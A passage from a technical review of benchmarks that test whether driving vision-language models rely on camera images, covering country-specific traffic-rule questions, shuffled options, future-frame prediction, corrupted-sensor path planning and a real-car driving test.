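Part of the contrast may come from the scoring. A model that falls back on the majority answer can score well on accuracy but poorly on an F1 score averaged over several actions, because it gets zero for every action it never predicts. Xie and colleagues don't specify how they averaged the scores or how many scenes they used, so it is unclear how much of the variation is due to chance. They list as a limitation that their results come only from DriveLM and may not carry over to other driving benchmarks, which is more cautious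 than their position on this check.

### Questions whose answer depends on the country

A model can often answer DriveLM questions adequately with general advice because most of the scenes call for ordinary driving. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) introduces 5,053 multiple-choice questions for which general advice should fail more often. The scenes come from public recordings in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US, and the correct answer depends on local traffic rules. The questions never name the country, so the model has to infer it from signs, number plates, road markings and vehicles.

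Ma and colleagues began with 13 kinds of situation where rules or habits differ between countries, such as turning at a red light, using a bus lane or entering a roundabout. They used an object detector and a large VLM to find matching scenes. The VLM then recorded the road layout, signals and other road users in each scene, and Ma and colleagues generated questions from these records. Some of the wrong options would be correct in another country. For example, turning right at a red light is often allowed in the US but generally not in Japan.

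They then kept each scene fixed, substituted other countries' rules, and discarded questions that did not depend on the local rule. This check and basic quality filtering reduced about 17,000 candidate questions to 5,800. A final check with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the 5,053 questions. On a sample, the model's verdicts agreed with those of human experts 91% of the time.

Removing the image from such a question removes both the traffic situation and the clues to the country, which the model needs to answer. DriveBench's perception questions, by contrast, still contain the coordinate cue when the frame is black.

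Ma and colleagues tested four models with the original image, a blurred image and no image, and varied the prompt. In the direct prompt, they asked only for the letter of an option. In the reasoning prompt, they asked the model to identify the country, recall its rule and describe the scene before answering. In the last prompt, they supplied the relevant rule. Each cell gives accuracy in percent with the original image, the blurred image and no image.

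| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Rule supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1 / 56.9 / 45.5 | 58.5 / 56.8 / 41.7 | 72.2 / 70.3 / 66.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0 / 58.9 / 48.5 | 57.4 / 53.3 / 44.1 | 77.2 / 74.2 / 65.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8 / 57.0 / 47.2 | 50.5 / 50.9 / 37.0 | 77.7 / 75.1 / 64.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.2 / 43.1 / 40.5 | 43.2 / 40.0 / 36.9 | 57.1 / 56.1 / 57.3 |

With the direct and reasoning prompts, the three stronger models lose 11 to 17 points without an image. Blurring lowers their accuracy by at most four points, and Qwen3-VL does very slightly better with blurred images under the reasoning prompt. With 5,053 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 0.7 points, compared with 3.5 for DriveBench's 200 perception questions. A drop of two or three points from blurring is therefore probably real here, but could easily go undetected in DriveBench.

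With the direct prompt, the three models keep between 78% and 84% of the benefit they get from the image when it is blurred. Ma and colleagues infer that the models use the coarse structure of the scene but rarely depend on fine detail. The results fit that explanation, but they tested only one kind of damage, a Gaussian blur comparable to the middle of five levels in a standard corruption benchmark. Snow or darkness might do more harm. They also did not have people answer the questions from the blurred images, so the blur may have left most of the signs and markings recognisable.

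LLaVA-1.6's accuracy hardly changes with the direct prompt or with the rule supplied. Ma and colleagues describe it as flat to within about two points, but under the reasoning prompt it falls 6.3 points without the image. The instructions may explain this drop. When there is no image, the direct prompt tells the model so and tells it to use general knowledge. The reasoning prompt stays unchanged, so the model has to describe a scene it can't see and then reason from that description.

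LLaVA-1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, although the exact versions may differ between the two benchmarks. On DriveBench, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT fell from 55% to 34.5% on perception questions when the frames were black, one of the larger drops. Taken alone, this drop suggests that the model needs the image, but the direct results on the country questions suggest the opposite.

Text still helps a great deal on these questions. Without the image, the three stronger models choose the right option 46% to 49% of the time with the direct prompt, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models default to cautious actions such as slowing down or yielding, which are often correct. They don't report the score for always giving the same answer, so it is unclear how much of the models' score comes from a few common answers and how much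 from the wording of each question.

Without the image, Gemma3 loses 14.6 points, but only 5.8 when it is given the rule. The rule makes little difference for the other two strong models. InternVL3 still loses 11.7 points and Qwen3-VL 13.1, presumably because a rule about turning on red is of limited use to a model that can't see the traffic light.

Accuracy can also understate how much a model uses the image. With the direct prompt, Qwen3-VL answers 96.4% of the US perception questions correctly but only 15.6% of the Japanese ones, worse than chance. When the model is given the relevant rule, its accuracy on the Japanese questions rises to 94.5%. Ma and colleagues explain that models often detect the relevant clue, such as Japan's triangular stop sign, but connect it with the wrong rule. Such an answer is based on the image but is still wrong, so it doesn't add to the gap between accuracy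 with and without the image.

### Shuffled options and frames from the future

A driving assistant should also give the same answer when only the order of the options changes. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* with FutureVQA, a set of 2,700 human-written questions about individual driving clips. They shuffled the four options between rounds and counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option in every round.

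Accuracy has to fall under this rule, because a lucky guess seldom succeeds four times in a row. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Its expected accuracies are

$$A_1 = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad A_4 = k + \frac{1-k}{4^4}$$

for one round and for four. The last column of the table applies this calculation to each model's accuracy in a single round.

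| Model | One round | Four rounds | Four rounds, expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.1% | 69.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 66.1% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.0% | 42.3% | 48.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 55.1% | 33.8% | 40.4% |
| CogVLM 17B | 53.1% | 29.3% | 37.7% |

Guessing would account for about two thirds to three quarters of each drop. The rest suggests that the order of the options sometimes makes a model miss a question it would otherwise get right.

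Chang and colleagues explain the drops in two incompatible ways. When they define their measures, they attribute the drops to preferences that shift with the order of the options, not to uniform guessing, but when they discuss the results, they attribute most of the drop to random guessing. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that always picks the first option when it is unsure is right a quarter of the time after shuffling, the same as one that guesses at random. Counting how often each model chose each position would distinguish them.

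A model can give consistent answers without using the image. LLaVA-1.5 would pass this test on DriveBench's perception questions because it always gives the same default answer. But on FutureVQA, which has no obvious default, its answers often change with the order of the options.

Chang and colleagues also withheld images in a way that is closer to ordinary driving than a black frame. They gave the models the past five seconds of a clip and asked about the scene between 1 and 12 seconds later. These are the accuracies over repeated rounds, with the result for the actual frame in the first column:

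| Model | Actual frame | 1 second ahead | 4 seconds ahead | 12 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 69.1% | 61.9% | 49.5% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 59.1% | 41.1% | 31.6% |
| LLaVA-Video | 58.1% | 53.7% | 46.5% | 43.4% |

GPT-4o's accuracy halves between the actual frame and 12 seconds ahead. On DriveBench's perception questions, its accuracy barely changed when the frames were blacked out, so that result is a poor guide to how it performs when evidence is missing in general. LLaVA-Video, which was also trained on video, has the lowest accuracy of the three models with the actual frame and the highest at 12 seconds.

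The 12-second scores may not be a reliable measure of foresight, because some of the questions may be answerable without images. A road with parked cars usually still has parked cars 12 seconds later, and a model might guess that from the question alone. The main results don't include a run with black frames, which would show how much the five seconds of video contributed.

Training reduced the decline somewhat. Chang and colleagues had a model describe the actual future frame, then trained a copy to produce the same description from the earlier frames alone. This training, combined with a prompt telling the model to reason forward step by step, raised accuracy at 12 seconds from 38.1% to 43.6%, while accuracy with the actual frame stayed at about 64%. The model may have become better at predicting from the earlier frames, or it may have learned what usually happens on roads.

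### Newer models on DriveBench itself

A brief search found no DriveBench scores for models newer than the original 12, not even for the most capable commercial ones, so this report has no newer text-only scores to compare with GPT-4o's. The closest substitutes are the RoboSense entries, which used Qwen2.5-VL on similar questions, and Mammen and colleagues' tests of five recent models on damaged images, but neither includes black frames.

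Developers of driving models may be using other tests. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports results on LingoQA, where a language model judges free-text answers, and on WaymoQA, which concentrates on dangerous situations seen from several cameras. It also includes a private set of decisions in Chinese city traffic. Better scores on such tests would not show whether a model had come to rely more on the image, unless the developers also reported a run without the image.

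The country questions give some evidence about newer models. InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL are successors to the InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL models in DriveBench, and both clearly do worse without the image. But the questions also differ, so the drop can't be attributed to progress between generations. Running Qwen2-VL on the country questions, or Qwen3-VL on DriveBench, would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the questions.

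### Planned paths instead of answers

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their findings extend to models that plan a car's path. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RoboDriveVLM* with six kinds of sensor corruption, each at three levels: darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur. Their test covers 5,689 frames from 250 nuScenes scenes, and the models plan the next three seconds of driving.

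Their first measure is the distance between the planned position and the one the human driver actually reached:

$$L_2 = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + d_3}{3}$$

Here *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the average distances in metres at one, two and three seconds. The other measure is the collision rate, the percentage of planned paths that would hit something in the recording, also averaged over the three time points. The table compares clean images with the hardest level of darkness.

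| Model | Distance error, clean → dark | Collision rate, clean → dark |
|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM, rebuilt | 0.69 → 0.94 m | 0.29 → 0.54% |
| OpenEMMA, rebuilt | 0.95 → 1.09 m | 0.58 → 0.56% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 → 0.89 m | 0.18 → 0.45% |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.39 → 0.91 m | 0.14 → 0.46% |

RoboDriveVLM is Liao and colleagues' own model. They rebuilt two existing designs, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, around the same VLM and trained them on nuScenes alone. The original DriveVLM also used private training data, so its results could differ.

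The distance errors of both versions of RoboDriveVLM more than double in the dark, so their paths depend on the camera images. The collision rates rise too, but they are based on few collisions. If the percentages are shares of the 5,689 frames, the rebuilt DriveVLM goes from about 16 collisions to 31. Consecutive frames from one scene can also contain the same collision, so the doubling in collisions is less certain than the rise in distance error.

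RoboDriveVLM's error depends heavily on how dark the images are. With lidar and radar, the error is 0.39 m at the easy level of darkness, 0.40 m at moderate and 0.91 m at hard. A test that used only the moderate level would have suggested that darkness doesn't affect the model. Some of DriveBench's steady scores could likewise be due to mild corruptions, since the strength of its corruptions is unknown.

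Liao and colleagues added lidar and radar to make the model more robust. In fog, this reduced the error at the hard level from 0.75 m to 0.44 m. In the hardest darkness, the full model did no better than the camera-only version. They had left the lidar data undamaged, since lidar doesn't need daylight, but the dark images still affected the model's path.

OpenEMMA's error, by contrast, is between 1.07 and 1.11 m for every corruption at every level, compared with 0.95 m for clean images. If image damage caused the increase, the error should be smaller at the easy levels than at the hard ones. Another difference between the clean and corrupted runs may have caused it, in which case the image hardly affected OpenEMMA's planned path.

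When an image is damaged, path error is more sensitive than answer accuracy to small changes in what the model perceives. A path consists of numbers, so such a change can move it by a few centimetres and alter the error, whereas a multiple-choice answer would often stay the same.

However, a planner may receive data on how the car has been moving. The rebuilt DriveVLM receives the car's path over the past two seconds, and OpenEMMA receives five seconds of speed and curvature. Continuing the same motion is usually a good plan, much as "Going ahead" is usually a good answer.

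The average error also hides mistakes at the moments when seeing matters most. Suppose a car should brake at 1 metre per second squared, but the planner keeps its speed constant. After *t* seconds, the planned position is wrong by *t*²/2 metres, which is 0.5, 2 and 4.5 m at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, or 2.3 m on average. If a planner made this mistake in one frame out of ten and was otherwise unaffected, its overall error would rise by only 0.23 m. The rebuilt DriveVLM's error rose by about that much in the dark, although its mistakes may have been spread more evenly.

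Liao and colleagues conclude that planners built on language models withstand sensor damage better than conventional ones. Averaged over the three levels of motion blur, UniAD's collision rate rises from 0.13% to 1.18%, while the rebuilt DriveVLM's rises from 0.29% to 0.38%. But a planner that relies less on its cameras would also be less affected when they are damaged. Liao and colleagues did not test the planners with black frames or compare them with a simple program that continues the car's recent motion, so the results don't show whether the language-model planners are robust to damaged images or make little use of images at all.

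All these paths were compared with recordings, in which a bad plan doesn't change what the cameras record next. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, had general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in a car park. The models received camera frames and set the steering and speed, and the car could keep moving while they were computing a response.

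GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. No other attempt by Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6 got past the halfway point. Steering around cones on general knowledge alone would be hard, so Astra probably used the frames. However, each model had up to three attempts in one conversation, and two of the four improved considerably between attempts, so Astra may have remembered part of the course from its first attempt.
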